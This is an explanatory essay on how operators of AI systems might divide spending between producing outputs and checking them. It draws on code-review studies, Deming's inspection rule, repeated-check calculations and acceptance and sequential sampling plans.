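# How Much Compute Should Go to Checking AI Outputs Versus Producing Them

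## The decision and the quantities it depends on

An AI system that writes code, answers questions or drafts reports gets some of its outputs wrong, and its operator has a limited budget for dealing with these errors. The operator spends part of it on production (a stronger model, more reasoning time or several attempts at the same task) and part on checks by a test suite, a proof checker, a second language model or a person. Checkers make mistakes too, so some of the budget may go to meta-evaluation, which means measuring the checker's accuracy. Factories faced much the same choice between better machines and more inspectors long before language models.

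The producer is the model or system that makes the output, and the checker is whatever judges it. Researchers often call these the generator and the verifier. The checking share is the compute used for checking divided by the compute used for production and checking combined.

The split has become pressing by 2026 because production has sped up and checking has not kept pace. The best evidence comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%, and the three economists attribute the gap to human stages such as review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 firms. Coding agents there raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests (proposed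 code changes awaiting review) by 23%, but review took longer and the rise in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero. According to the software blogger Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a November update of the same study estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If that estimate holds up, checking already takes a growing share of human time.

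In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and found that 56% had more difficulty than before keeping up with code reviews, while 22% had less. Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey.

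### An agent that submits code changes

Take a software team whose AI agent submits code changes. An automated reviewer reads each change and either accepts it, in which case it goes into the product, or rejects it. The quantities that matter, with illustrative values, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| g | cost of producing one output | $10 |
| p | error rate: probability that an output is wrong before any check | 0.20 |
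| L | stakes: loss from accepting and using a wrong output | $1,000 |
| c | cost of checking one output once | $20 |
| d | catch rate: probability that the checker rejects a wrong output | 0.80 |
| r | false-rejection rate: probability that the checker rejects a correct output | 0.10 |
| R | cost of each false rejection | $30 |

Some of these values have some basis in practice. Anthropic sells an automated reviewer that runs a team of agents on each pull request, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says a review costs $15–25 and takes about 20 minutes on average. (That reviewer only comments, and a person still approves the change, so the example is simpler than the real arrangement.) The value of p is a guess with some support. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding agent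 Codex. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written on its own, and 46% of those comments were followed by a code change. If each of those pull requests drew a single comment, these rates imply that roughly one change in six had something worth fixing. R represents 15 minutes of an engineer's time, at $120 an hour, spent finding out that nothing was wrong.

L is the hardest quantity to estimate because it varies widely between changes and the size of a change predicts it poorly. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service.

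### Tokens, dollars and hours

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes inference compute, the arithmetic needed to run a trained model. *Is a compute crunch coming*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, puts this at two operations per token for each active parameter (each learned number the model uses for that token), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. A checker with a tenth of the producer's active parameters therefore does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

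Providers charge less for input tokens, the text a user supplies, than for output tokens, the text the model generates. OpenAI counts the hidden tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers as output. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million for input cached from an earlier request. Checking involves a lot of reading, so it tends to cost less per token than production, even on the same model.

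The checking share can change substantially with the unit used to measure it. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and co-authors, 2026) reports token use for 30 programming tasks run through ChatDev, a system in which copies of GPT-5 play the roles in a software company. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, and initial coding took 8.6%. Counting only those two stages, the checking share is 87% in tokens, and about the same in compute if one model does both jobs. But 51% of the review tokens were input, compared with 7% of the coding tokens. The experiment didn't use Fable 5.2, but at that model's prices, as an illustration, a million coding tokens would cost about $38 and a million review tokens about $24, which lowers the checking share to 81% in money. If all the review input were billed at the lower price for stored input, the share would be 78%. If a model a tenth of the size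 did the reviewing with the same number of tokens, the checking share in compute would fall to around 41%.

All of these figures are too high as measures of pure checking, because in ChatDev's review stage the agents also rewrite the code.

The checking share also changes when it is measured in human time. In the running example, the automated check takes $20 of the $30 spent on each change, a checking share of 67%. Suppose an engineer also reads every change for 15 minutes, at a cost of $30. The share in money is now $50 out of $60, or 83%, and the share in human time is 100%, since the agent wrote the code without help. A team with plenty of compute and few reviewers will care most about the share in human time. It should also value an hour of review at more than the hourly wage, based on what the reviewer could otherwise have done with that hour.

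### Four outcomes of a check

An output is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it. With the example's values, 100 changes divide up like this:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | p(1 − d): 4 changes, each costing L | pd: 16 changes, errors caught |
| Output is right | (1 − p)(1 − r): 72 changes, no loss | (1 − p)r: 8 changes, each costing R |

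The check cuts the error rate among accepted changes from 20% to about 5% (4 out of 76). A third of its rejections (8 out of 24) are mistaken, even though r is only 0.10, because right changes outnumber wrong ones four to one before the check.

Published figures on checkers often concern that second proportion and can be mistaken for r. Anthropic, for instance, reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, which is a share of findings rather than of correct outputs. If each finding is treated as a rejection, and p and d are the same as in the example, a 1% share of mistaken rejections would correspond to an r of about 0.2%. The Anthropic figure also depends on engineers actually marking the findings they disagree with, and it can't be used to estimate d, since nobody marks an error that the reviewer missed.

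### Gating, selecting and judging a batch

In the example so far the check is a gate: one output comes in, and the verdict decides whether it goes through.

A team can also use the checker to select. The agent makes several attempts at the same change, and the team takes one that the checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a compact formula for this case, in which the chance of ending up with a correct output is the probability that the checker accepts at least one attempt, times the proportion of accepted attempts that are correct. In the example the checker accepts a single attempt with probability 0.76, and 94.7% of what it accepts is correct (72 out of 76). One attempt therefore gives an accepted, correct change 72% of the time. Three independent attempts give 1 − 0.24³ = 98.6% for the first factor and 93.4% overall, at three times the cost. Further attempts push the first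 factor towards 1 and leave the second where it was, so success can never pass 94.7%, the precision ceiling for this checker. The assumption of independence is generous, as attempts by one model tend to fail on the same tasks. (Anyone who looks the formula up should note that p there is the probability that an attempt is *correct*.)

A team can also use checking to judge a whole batch. Suppose the agent has made the same kind of edit in 2,000 places. Checking every edit would cost $40,000. The team could instead check a random 50 for $1,000, accept the batch if no more than two are wrong, and otherwise send all of it back. Manufacturers call this acceptance sampling, and it became common during the Second World War. Here the catch rate is the probability of rejecting a bad batch, which depends on the sample size as well as the checker. Any batch the team accepts will still contain some wrong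 edits among those it didn't check.

What counts as a good checker depends on its use. Trębacz and colleagues describe two checkers at OpenAI. One grades code automatically while a model is in training, where they want to catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms. The other comments on engineers' pull requests, where they deliberately accepted a lower catch rate to keep false alarms down. They reason that people bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and it then catches nothing. On that view, R is much more than 15 minutes of an engineer's time.

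### What the budget should minimise

For a gate, the expected cost of one output is the cost of making it, the cost of checking it, and the expected losses from the two kinds of mistake:

C = g + c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)rR

In the example, this comes to $10 + $20 + $40 + $2.40 = $72.40. Without the check it would be g + pL = $210, so the check is well worth it. If L were $100, the change would cost $36.40 with the check and $30 without it, and the team would do better to skip the check. The break-even value of L lies between $100 and the value used in the example.

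The formula leaves out the cost of redoing changes that the checker correctly rejects. In this example, that cost is at most another $10 on 16% of changes, or $1.60 per change. When redoing the work is expensive, g should include this cost.

Trębacz and colleagues use a close relative of this objective to decide whether their reviewer should raise a particular point:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

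"Correct" here describes the reviewer's finding, so a correct finding means the code is wrong. C(saved) corresponds to L and C(false alarm) to R. The middle term has no counterpart in the running example, where a rejection takes effect without anyone confirming it. In practice, someone usually has to read the finding and decide whether to believe it, which is part of the cost of checking.

One set of values cannot describe every task. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) makes this argument for systems that generate candidates, score them and send the best to a resource-intensive verifier. Easy tasks may need only a few candidates and one verification, while hard tasks may need orders of magnitude more generation, so any fixed policy wastes compute on easy tasks or searches too little on hard ones. L also varies. An average L of $1,000 might come from ten changes at $1,000 each, or from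 nine at almost nothing and one at $10,000. In the second case, most of the checking budget should go to the $10,000 change.

### The marginal rule

Write x for spending on production, y for spending on checks and z for spending on tests of the checker, and let Λ(x, y, z) be the expected loss from missed errors and false rejections that remains. At the best split,

−∂Λ/∂x = −∂Λ/∂y = −∂Λ/∂z

Each term is the amount by which one more dollar spent on that use reduces the expected loss. If the terms differ, the split is not the best one, because moving a dollar from the use with the smaller term to the use with the larger one lowers the loss without increasing spending. When the total budget is open, spending should continue until the last dollar removes one dollar of loss. When the budget is too tight to reach that point, spending has to stop while the last dollar in each use still removes more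 than a dollar of loss.

Suppose the team in the example has another $5 to spend per change. Longer reasoning by the agent would lower p from 0.20 to 0.18, reducing expected loss by $3.94. A deeper review would raise d from 0.80 to 0.85, reducing it by $10, so the review is the better use of the money. Without a checker, the same improvement in the agent would have reduced expected loss by $20. Production and checking are partial substitutes because a good checker catches most of the errors that a better producer would have avoided, and improving the producer leaves fewer errors to catch.

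*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared checks after the first answer with a longer first attempt on mathematics problems, at equal budgets. Checking selected answers was the best option after the first answer, but longer initial reasoning did better for the same compute. This result applies to the problems tested, and a different p, d or price per token could reverse it.

The rule assumes that returns diminish in each use, and there is some evidence that they do in automated code review. When Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's budget, a small fraction of the producer's token spending found a large share of the known serious problems, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. (The test set held only problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so new finds did not count.) In the running example, halving r saves just $1.20 per change, so that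 extra budget would not be worth spending unless R is much larger than $30. Some spending also yields little until it is complete. Half a test suite, for example, may catch nothing that matters, in which case it makes sense to compare whole suites, or a suite with none. If even the first dollar in some use removes less than the last dollar elsewhere, that use should get nothing.

Spending on z works less directly, because measuring a checker does not improve it. Suppose the team believes that d is 0.80 but it is actually 0.50. Missed errors then cost $100 per change instead of the $40 the team expects. If a test revealed this, the team might add a second check or go back to human review. If no test result would change what the team does, the test would not reduce losses and z should be zero.

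## When one more check pays for itself

The marginal rule is easiest to apply when the only decision is whether to check an output or let it through. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out this case for factories that buy parts. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* (Deming, 1989), the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis* (1986), compares inspecting every part on arrival with inspecting none and repairing the assemblies that later fail the final test.

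### Deming's rule

Let p be the fraction of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting an assembly that failed because of a defective part. Let k be the average cost of finding a good replacement. The average cost per part is then

- k₁ + pk if the factory inspects every part
- p(k₂ + k) if it inspects none

The factory has to replace a defective part in either case, so pk cancels out. Inspection is cheaper when pk₂ is greater than k₁, which gives Deming's rule. Inspect everything if

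p > k₁/k₂

and otherwise inspect nothing. In the notation of the code example, k₁ is c and k₂ is L.

Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge had told him that this made statistical quality control unnecessary. Replacing a defective circuit after assembly cost $30, so testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1%, but only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were defective. Testing therefore wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits, which was almost 10% of the manufacturing cost.

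The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The factory considers one part at a time, and replacements are available.
- Inspection never makes a mistake.
- A defective part always makes the assembly fail the final test, and a good part never does.
- The factory tests every assembly before it leaves the plant.
- The supplier's process is in "statistical control", which means that defects occur at random around a stable rate. Factories look for this on control charts, which plot results over time against limits calculated from the process's own output.

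Some of these matter less than others. If the factory has to scrap a failed assembly instead of repairing it, the break-even rate becomes k₁/(k₂(1 − p)), which is almost the same when p is small. The final test matters more, because an AI system often has nothing like it. A missed error then reaches the user, and k₂ is much harder to estimate than a repair bill. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the formula but points out that damage to a company's reputation dominates the cost of a missed defect and is hard to quantify. Still, the rule only requires knowing whether p is above or below the break-even rate. Testing the television circuits would not have paid unless a missed defect cost more than $2,000, over 60 times the actual figure.

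In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection technology in manufacturing, compared the rule with practice in several factories. Practice matched the rule, and inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. Papadakis chose the cases to show the rule at work, so they are weak evidence of how often factories get the decision right. (The television maker got it wrong.) Deming wanted factories to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but several of these factories were still inspecting everything after a long time and had no prospect of stopping.

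### Why checking half is never best

When p is close to the break-even point, checking half the outputs might look like a sensible compromise. Under Deming's assumptions it never beats the better of the two extremes. Suppose that each of N outputs is wrong with the same known probability p, independently of the others, and that the total cost is just the sum of the costs of the individual outputs. Leaving out replacements, which cost the same under every policy, checking m of the outputs costs on average

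Npk₂ − m(pk₂ − k₁)

This is a straight line in m, so its lowest point is at m = 0 or m = N. Deciding after each check whether to continue can't improve on this, because the results so far give no information about the unchecked outputs. The argument also holds if the checker makes mistakes, provided its mistakes on different outputs are independent. Such mistakes change the slope of the line, and so the break-even point, but the line stays straight.

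Near the break-even failure rate, inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing, so the choice hardly matters. Deming preferred to inspect everything in that case, to gather information quickly. One car maker tested engines for $20 each, which saved money only if more than one in 48 failed. If 2% failed, dropping the test would have saved about 80 cents an engine, but Deming advised the company to keep testing while it improved the engines.

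The all-or-none result fails when costs don't simply add up. Suppose a customer imposes a penalty only if a batch contains more than two wrong outputs. With a perfect checker, the team can leave the last two outputs unchecked, so checking everything is wasteful. Checking nothing, though, may be very expensive. Partial checking can also be best when each further check costs more than the last, for example because reviewers have to work overtime. The result also fails when checking one output reveals something about the others, which is the basis of the main objection to Deming's rule.

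### A checker that makes mistakes

A real checker has a catch rate d below 1 and a false-rejection rate r above 0. The earlier cost formula for a gate allows for both, and comparing its result with the cost of skipping the check shows that the check pays for itself when

pdL > c + (1 − p)rR

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is its price plus the cost of its false alarms. With a perfect checker (d = 1 and r = 0), the inequality reduces to Deming's rule. For the automated code reviewer in the earlier example, the right side is $22.40 and pd is 0.16, so the check pays for itself when L is above $140.

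Allowing for the checker's mistakes can change whether a check is worthwhile. William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, gave Deming the example of a department that processes transactions. Verifying a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. The break-even error rate is one in 2,000, so Deming recommended verifying everything. But he also remarked that a human verifier may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a verifier who finds half of them prevents an average loss of 25 cents per transaction, exactly the cost of verification, so any false alarms would make verification lose money. A verifier who finds two-thirds saves a net 8 cents or so per transaction, a third of the 25 cents that the simple rule implies.

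Satterthwaite and Grad (2022) also subtract the cost of reworking a defective piece from the loss it would have caused, since finding the defect saves only the difference. In the code example, where redoing a change costs $10, this raises the break-even stakes from $140 to $150. If the rework costs more than the defect would, looking for defects is pointless, and Satterthwaite and Grad thought their readers would be surprised how often this happens. Their General Electric paper, *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, is undated but comes from the era of slide rules; 2022 is the archive's date.

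They also multiply the cost of a complaint by the probability that a defect leads to one, because most defects never cause trouble. L should be weighted by probability in the same way. If a bug would cost $10,000 when triggered, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone will ever trigger it, L is $1,000.

### Checking the same output again

Another check can be worthwhile only if the checker is imperfect and so leaves some errors behind. We can use the same formula to decide whether it is, with the lower error rate among the outputs that passed.

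As an illustration, take a cheap checker with c = $0.50, d = 0.8, r = 0.05 and R = $5, and a producer with an error rate of 5%. Assume that repeated checks are independent, so a second check catches 80% of whatever errors the first one missed. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. The first check accepts 100 of the wrong ones and 9,025 of the right ones, which leaves an error rate of 100/9,125, or 1.10%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In general, the error rate after a pass is

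p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

Using this repeatedly gives the error rate before each check, and the break-even formula then gives the stakes at which that check starts to pay:

| Check | Error rate before it | Pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $18 |
| Second | 1.10% | $85 |
| Third | 0.23% | $403 |
| Fourth | 0.05% | $1,910 |
| Fifth | 0.01% | $9,070 |

One check pays at L = $20, two at $200 and four at $2,000. Each pass divides the odds that an output is wrong by (1 − r)/(1 − d), which is 4.75 here, so each further check requires stakes nearly five times as high. The number of checks worth making therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the stakes, by about one and a half checks for every tenfold increase in L. This makes errors in estimating L less serious than they might seem. An operator who overestimates it by a factor of ten will waste only a check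 or two per output. (The checking share is a separate matter, because spending on production may rise with the stakes too.)

False rejections also accumulate, and four checks reject about 19% of correct outputs at least once. That is tolerable when each false rejection costs $5 and L is $2,000, but if that cost, R, were $50, the operator should stop after three checks.

Independence is a strong assumption. For critical calculations, Deming recommended that two people work separately and a machine compare their results. If each of them made one error in 1,000, he expected the combined error rate to be well below one in a million, because both would have to make the same mistake. Two calls to the same language model are more likely than two people to make the same mistake. If they do, later checks help less than the table implies.

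### When some outputs are riskier than others

So far every output has had the same p. Suppose instead that the 5% is an average over two groups: 80% of the outputs are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are difficult, with an error rate of 21%. With the same checker and L = $20, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.6%. An operator who knows only the average will check everything and gain 6 cents per output compared with checking nothing. One who can tell the groups apart will check only the difficult outputs and gain 53 cents. A signal that separates the groups is therefore worth up to 47 cents per output, almost as much as the check costs.

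The operator still checks either all or none of the outputs in each group, which comes to a fifth of the outputs overall. At higher stakes, the signal determines how many checks each output gets. With L = $200, an operator who knows only the average will check everything twice. With the signal, the best plan is to check routine outputs once and difficult ones three times, which takes fewer checks in total.

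The signal for choosing which outputs to check could be the part of a codebase that a change affects, or whether two attempts at the same question agree. It doesn't need to be very accurate if it takes little compute. Deming describes a strict version for factories where inspecting every part saves money but the reliable test is expensive. The factory first runs a cheap test, adjusted so that it passes no part the reliable test would reject, and then runs the reliable test only on the parts that fail. Signals about AI outputs are rarely guaranteed to catch every bad output in this way. An operator who stops checking routine outputs may not notice if the error rate among them rises from 1% to 10%.

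### Quality that is unknown or drifts

Deming concluded from his rule that manufacturers should abandon standard sampling plans and that teachers should stop teaching them. When a process is in good statistical control, he argued, testing a sample reveals no more about the rest of the lot than tossing a coin. In one of his examples, testing a subassembly costs $24, a missed defect costs $780 and 2% of subassemblies are defective. The break-even defect rate is 3.1%, so the factory should test none of them. Buyers often wrote a set of sampling tables called Military Standard 105D into contracts without considering the costs. Following it in this example would have doubled the total cost.

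The objection is that this argument requires p to be known and stable. Satterthwaite and Grad start from the same mathematics but design sampling plans. They agree that inspection would be useless if every lot had the same quality, because a buyer would accept all the lots or reject all of them. But some lots may be worse than others, and a sample helps identify which. They suggest that the inspector estimate the chance of a bad lot by considering what odds to offer in a bet on it.

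Deming's own account of factories lends this objection some support. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) writes that statistical control is not "a natural state for a manufacturing process". Factories achieve it by eliminating the causes of excessive variation one by one. This may be even harder for operators of AI systems, because a model update, a new prompt or a different mix of tasks can suddenly change p.

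Suppose an agent has made 2,000 similar edits. A perfect check costs $0.50 and a wrong edit costs $10, so checking breaks even at a 5% error rate. There is a 90% chance that the agent interpreted the instruction correctly, in which case 1% of the edits are wrong, and a 10% chance that it misread the instruction, in which case 30% are wrong. The average error rate is 3.9%. An operator who applies Deming's rule to that average will check nothing, at an expected cost of $780. Checking everything would cost $1,000. Checking 20 edits, and then the rest only if three or more of those are wrong, has an expected cost of about $305. This costs less because the 20 checks nearly always show whether the agent misread the instruction, and therefore whether the other 1,980 edits are worth checking.

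Deming accepted part of this. He acknowledged that a sample carries some information about the rest of the lot when quality swings unpredictably from one side of the break-even point to the other, which he called a "state of chaos." For factories in that state, he recommended a simple sampling rule devised by Joyce Orsini until they could bring the process under control. So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how often p is stable enough for the all-or-none rule to apply.

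Sampling adds little when a supplier has a long and excellent record. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in the last million. To halve the risk that a delivery of 1,000 parts brings a defect into production, the buyer would have to test about half of them. A single defective part would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and Baudin recommends then inspecting everything until the supplier has solved the problem.

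Even a buyer who is right to skip routine inspection has to keep measuring p. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a short tutorial on Deming's rule, cautions that buyers must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is in control. This becomes harder as quality improves. Deming calculated that at a rate of one defect in 5,000, a factory would have to inspect 80,000 parts to find 16 defective ones, and its estimate of p would still have a standard error of 25%. He added that the process might change before the factory finished inspecting those parts.

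## Checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them

An operator who can't count on a stable error rate has to keep checking some outputs. Acceptance sampling is the usual method for deciding how many to check and what to conclude from the results. Deming's objection to acceptance sampling is weak when the operator doesn't know whether every batch has the same quality.

### How a sampling plan works

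A simple plan has a sample size, n, and an acceptance number, a, which is the largest number of wrong outputs in the sample at which the operator still accepts the batch. Take again the agent that has made 2,000 similar edits. The team checks 100 of them at random and accepts the batch if at most two are wrong. If a fraction p of the edits is wrong, and the batch is much larger than the sample, the probability of acceptance is

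P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, a

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. For n = 100 and a = 2 this gives:

| Error rate in the batch | Probability that the team accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 8% | 1% |

A graph of these probabilities is the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal plan would accept every batch below some error rate and reject every batch above it, but only a check of the whole batch achieves that. Customers and suppliers therefore usually agree on one or two points of the curve. The acceptable quality limit, or AQL, is an error rate the customer can tolerate, at which the team should nearly always accept the batch. If the AQL is 1%, the team still rejects 8% of batches that just meet it. Statisticians call this the producer's risk, because the producer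 bears the loss. If the customer regards 5% as clearly too high, the 12% chance of accepting a batch with that error rate is the consumer's risk.

It is easy to mistake the AQL for a guarantee. Under this plan, a batch with three times the acceptable error rate has a 42% chance of getting through. The customer gets a firmer promise if the team checks every edit in the batches it rejects and fixes whatever it finds. Very bad batches then end up clean, and the worst case is an agent that gets about 2.3% of its edits wrong, which leaves an average of 1.3% wrong after inspection. (All of this assumes a checker that makes no mistakes.)

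Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of the Bell telephone company published the first cost-based plans in 1929. They looked for the plan that needed the least inspection for a given level of protection. The military tables that Deming criticised, MIL-STD-105, list plans by batch size and AQL and leave out costs. They became far more popular. Brown and Rutemiller, in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection under Military Standard 105D*, cite an estimate that more than 13,000 industrial plants bought or sold under the 1963 revision, 105D. The military cancelled the standard in 1995, but a civilian version survives.

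### Stopping early

Checking all 100 edits is wasteful when the first few dozen are enough to decide whether to accept the batch. In double sampling, the team checks a smaller sample first and takes a second one only if the result is unclear. For example, it could check 55 edits, accept the batch if none is wrong, and reject it if three or more are. If one or two are wrong, it checks another 55 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than two wrong edits.

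Sequential sampling extends the idea by deciding after every check whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. The team keeps a running ratio of the probability of its results at a 5% error rate to their probability at 1%. A wrong edit multiplies the ratio by 5, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.96 (0.95/0.99). The team rejects the batch when the ratio passes an upper limit and accepts it when the ratio falls below a lower one. Wald's formulas set the limits from the two risks, and for risks of 8% and 12% they are 11 and 0.13. With these limits, the team accepts the batch after 50 correct edits in a row, and each wrong edit postpones acceptance by 40 checks. It rejects the batch if it finds two wrong edits among the first 21, or three among the first 61.

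| Plan | Accepts at 1% wrong | Accepts at 5% wrong | Average checks at 1% | Average checks at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 92% | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Double | 91% | 11% | 77 | 78 |
| Sequential | 95% | 12% | 74 | 58 |

In these illustrative calculations, the sequential plan saves more when a batch is very good. If only 0.1% of edits are wrong, it needs about 52 checks. But its workload is unpredictable, and a team with ten reviewers working in parallel can't easily stop after each edit.

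Researchers have begun to use sequential methods on language models, mostly to make evaluations cheaper. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) considers how to test whether a change has made an AI agent worse. Detecting a ten-percentage-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. Fifty scenarios would take 5,000 runs, costing $25,000–75,000 for complex agents at $5–15 a run. In trials with five models and three scenarios, Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%, although Bhardwaj elsewhere puts the saving at about half.

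Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a related tool from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates a model's score and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. In nine tests, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool requires questions within a group to be statistically interchangeable and to come in random order. It is also much slower to stop when the success rate is below 1%, because a few early failures are weak evidence about whether a model can occasionally succeed.

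A team can't rely on the risks in the table above if it uses earlier results to choose its next check, or stops whenever it likes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) measures evidence with e-values instead, which control the false-alarm rate no matter how the auditor picks cases or when they stop.

### Adjusting inspection to recent results

A supplier's record is evidence too. MIL-STD-105D makes use of it through switching rules, which Brown and Rutemiller illustrate with batches of 150 metal castings and an AQL of 4%:

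- Under normal inspection, the inspector checks 20 castings and accepts the batch if at most two are defective.
- Two rejections in the last five batches lead to tightened inspection, which allows only one defective casting in 20. Five acceptances in a row restore normal inspection.
- Ten acceptances in a row can lead to reduced inspection, with a sample of only eight, if the ten samples together contained few enough defects. One bad result restores normal inspection.
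- After ten consecutive batches under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the manufacturer improves the process.

Reduced inspection also requires continuous production. For an AI system, the natural equivalent is that nobody has changed the model, its instructions or its tools since the system established its good record.

If exactly 4% of castings are defective, a cycle lasts an average of 671 batches. The inspector uses normal inspection for 431 of them, reduced inspection for 206 and tightened inspection for 24, then stops sampling and fully checks the last ten. Since the quality never changes, the cycle ends because of bad luck alone.

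### What sampling costs

In the same example, checking a casting costs $1.50, and the manufacturer has to check every casting in a rejected batch. Inspection costs an average of $0.24 per casting with batches of 150 and $0.14 with batches of 500. With batches of 60, it can cost more than three times as much as with batches of 500. The required sample jumps at certain batch sizes, so the cheapest choices are the sizes just before a jump (50, 90, 150, 280 and 500). The defect rate matters even more than batch size. If it is 5% instead of 4%, the cost at a batch size of 150 rises by 67%, mostly because more batches need a full check.

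That calculation leaves out the cost of missed defects. *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) includes it. In the paper's example, items come in batches of 100, and 4% of items are defective. A defect costs $10 if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later. Checking costs $1.80 per item in a sample and $1.20 per item in a full inspection. The total is $1.36 per item with sampling and $1.60 with full inspection.

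They don't give the cost of no inspection at all, which is 4% of $30, or $1.20 per item. Sampling therefore costs 16 cents more per item than no inspection as long as the error rate stays at 4%. The extra cost buys protection against a rise in the error rate. At 10%, no inspection would cost $3.00 per item and full inspection $2.20. Even if sampling led to full inspection the moment the rate rose to 10%, a sixth of production would have to be at that rate for the savings to cover the extra cost. If the rate rose to 20% instead, a twentieth would be enough.

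### Why the checked fraction falls as batches grow

The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many outputs are in it, and very little on how many are left outside. A larger batch raises the cost of a wrong decision, however, so it justifies somewhat more certainty. Anders Hald, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, worked out how much more in *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* (1964). In the cheapest plans, the sample grows in proportion to the logarithm of the batch size. The result holds for large batches under three conditions:

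- The costs of inspecting, accepting and rejecting a batch rise in a straight line with its error rate.
- The process that makes the batches has a single underlying error rate, or switches between two.
- The operator fixes one point on the operating characteristic curve in advance, such as a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects.

One of Hald's examples uses the fixed point just mentioned. Normal batches have 1% defects, and rejecting a batch means checking the rest of it at the same price per item. The last column below comes from the binomial formula.

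| Batch size | Sample | Fraction checked | Acceptance number | Chance of rejecting a normal batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 105 | 21% | 2 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 132 | 13% | 3 | 4.4% |
| 2,000 | 158 | 8% | 4 | 2.2% |

Each doubling of the batch adds 26 or 27 checks to the sample and halves the risk of rejecting a normal batch. A mistaken rejection leads to about twice as many extra checks in a batch twice the size, so the expected number of extra checks from these mistakes stays almost level, at 35 to 41 per batch. The sample grows with the logarithm of the batch size because each additional check reduces the risk by a roughly constant percentage.

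Hald later doubted that the second condition was realistic, reporting in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (1978) that quality usually varies continuously from batch to batch. Some batches then lie close to the dividing line between good and bad, and classifying them correctly takes much larger samples. With the consumer's risk fixed, the best sample size grows as the batch size to the power of two-thirds, so a batch ten times larger needs a sample 4.6 times larger. If the aim is only to limit the average error rate after inspection, the sample size levels off instead. The checked fraction falls as batches grow in all of these cases, but at different rates. With continuously varying quality, a sample between half and twice the ideal size raises the avoidable cost by at most about 14%.

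The fraction of outputs that must be checked does not fall as a batch grows if a few errors are enough to spoil a batch of any size. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) treats an AI-written document as a batch of claims. In its main example, a document is equally likely to be fully reliable or to contain two false claims, and a reviewer passes it if a random sample of its claims contains no false one. To be 80% sure that a document which passes is reliable, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. Checking only five claims gives 82% confidence in the 10-claim document but 53% in the 80-claim one, compared with 50% before any check.

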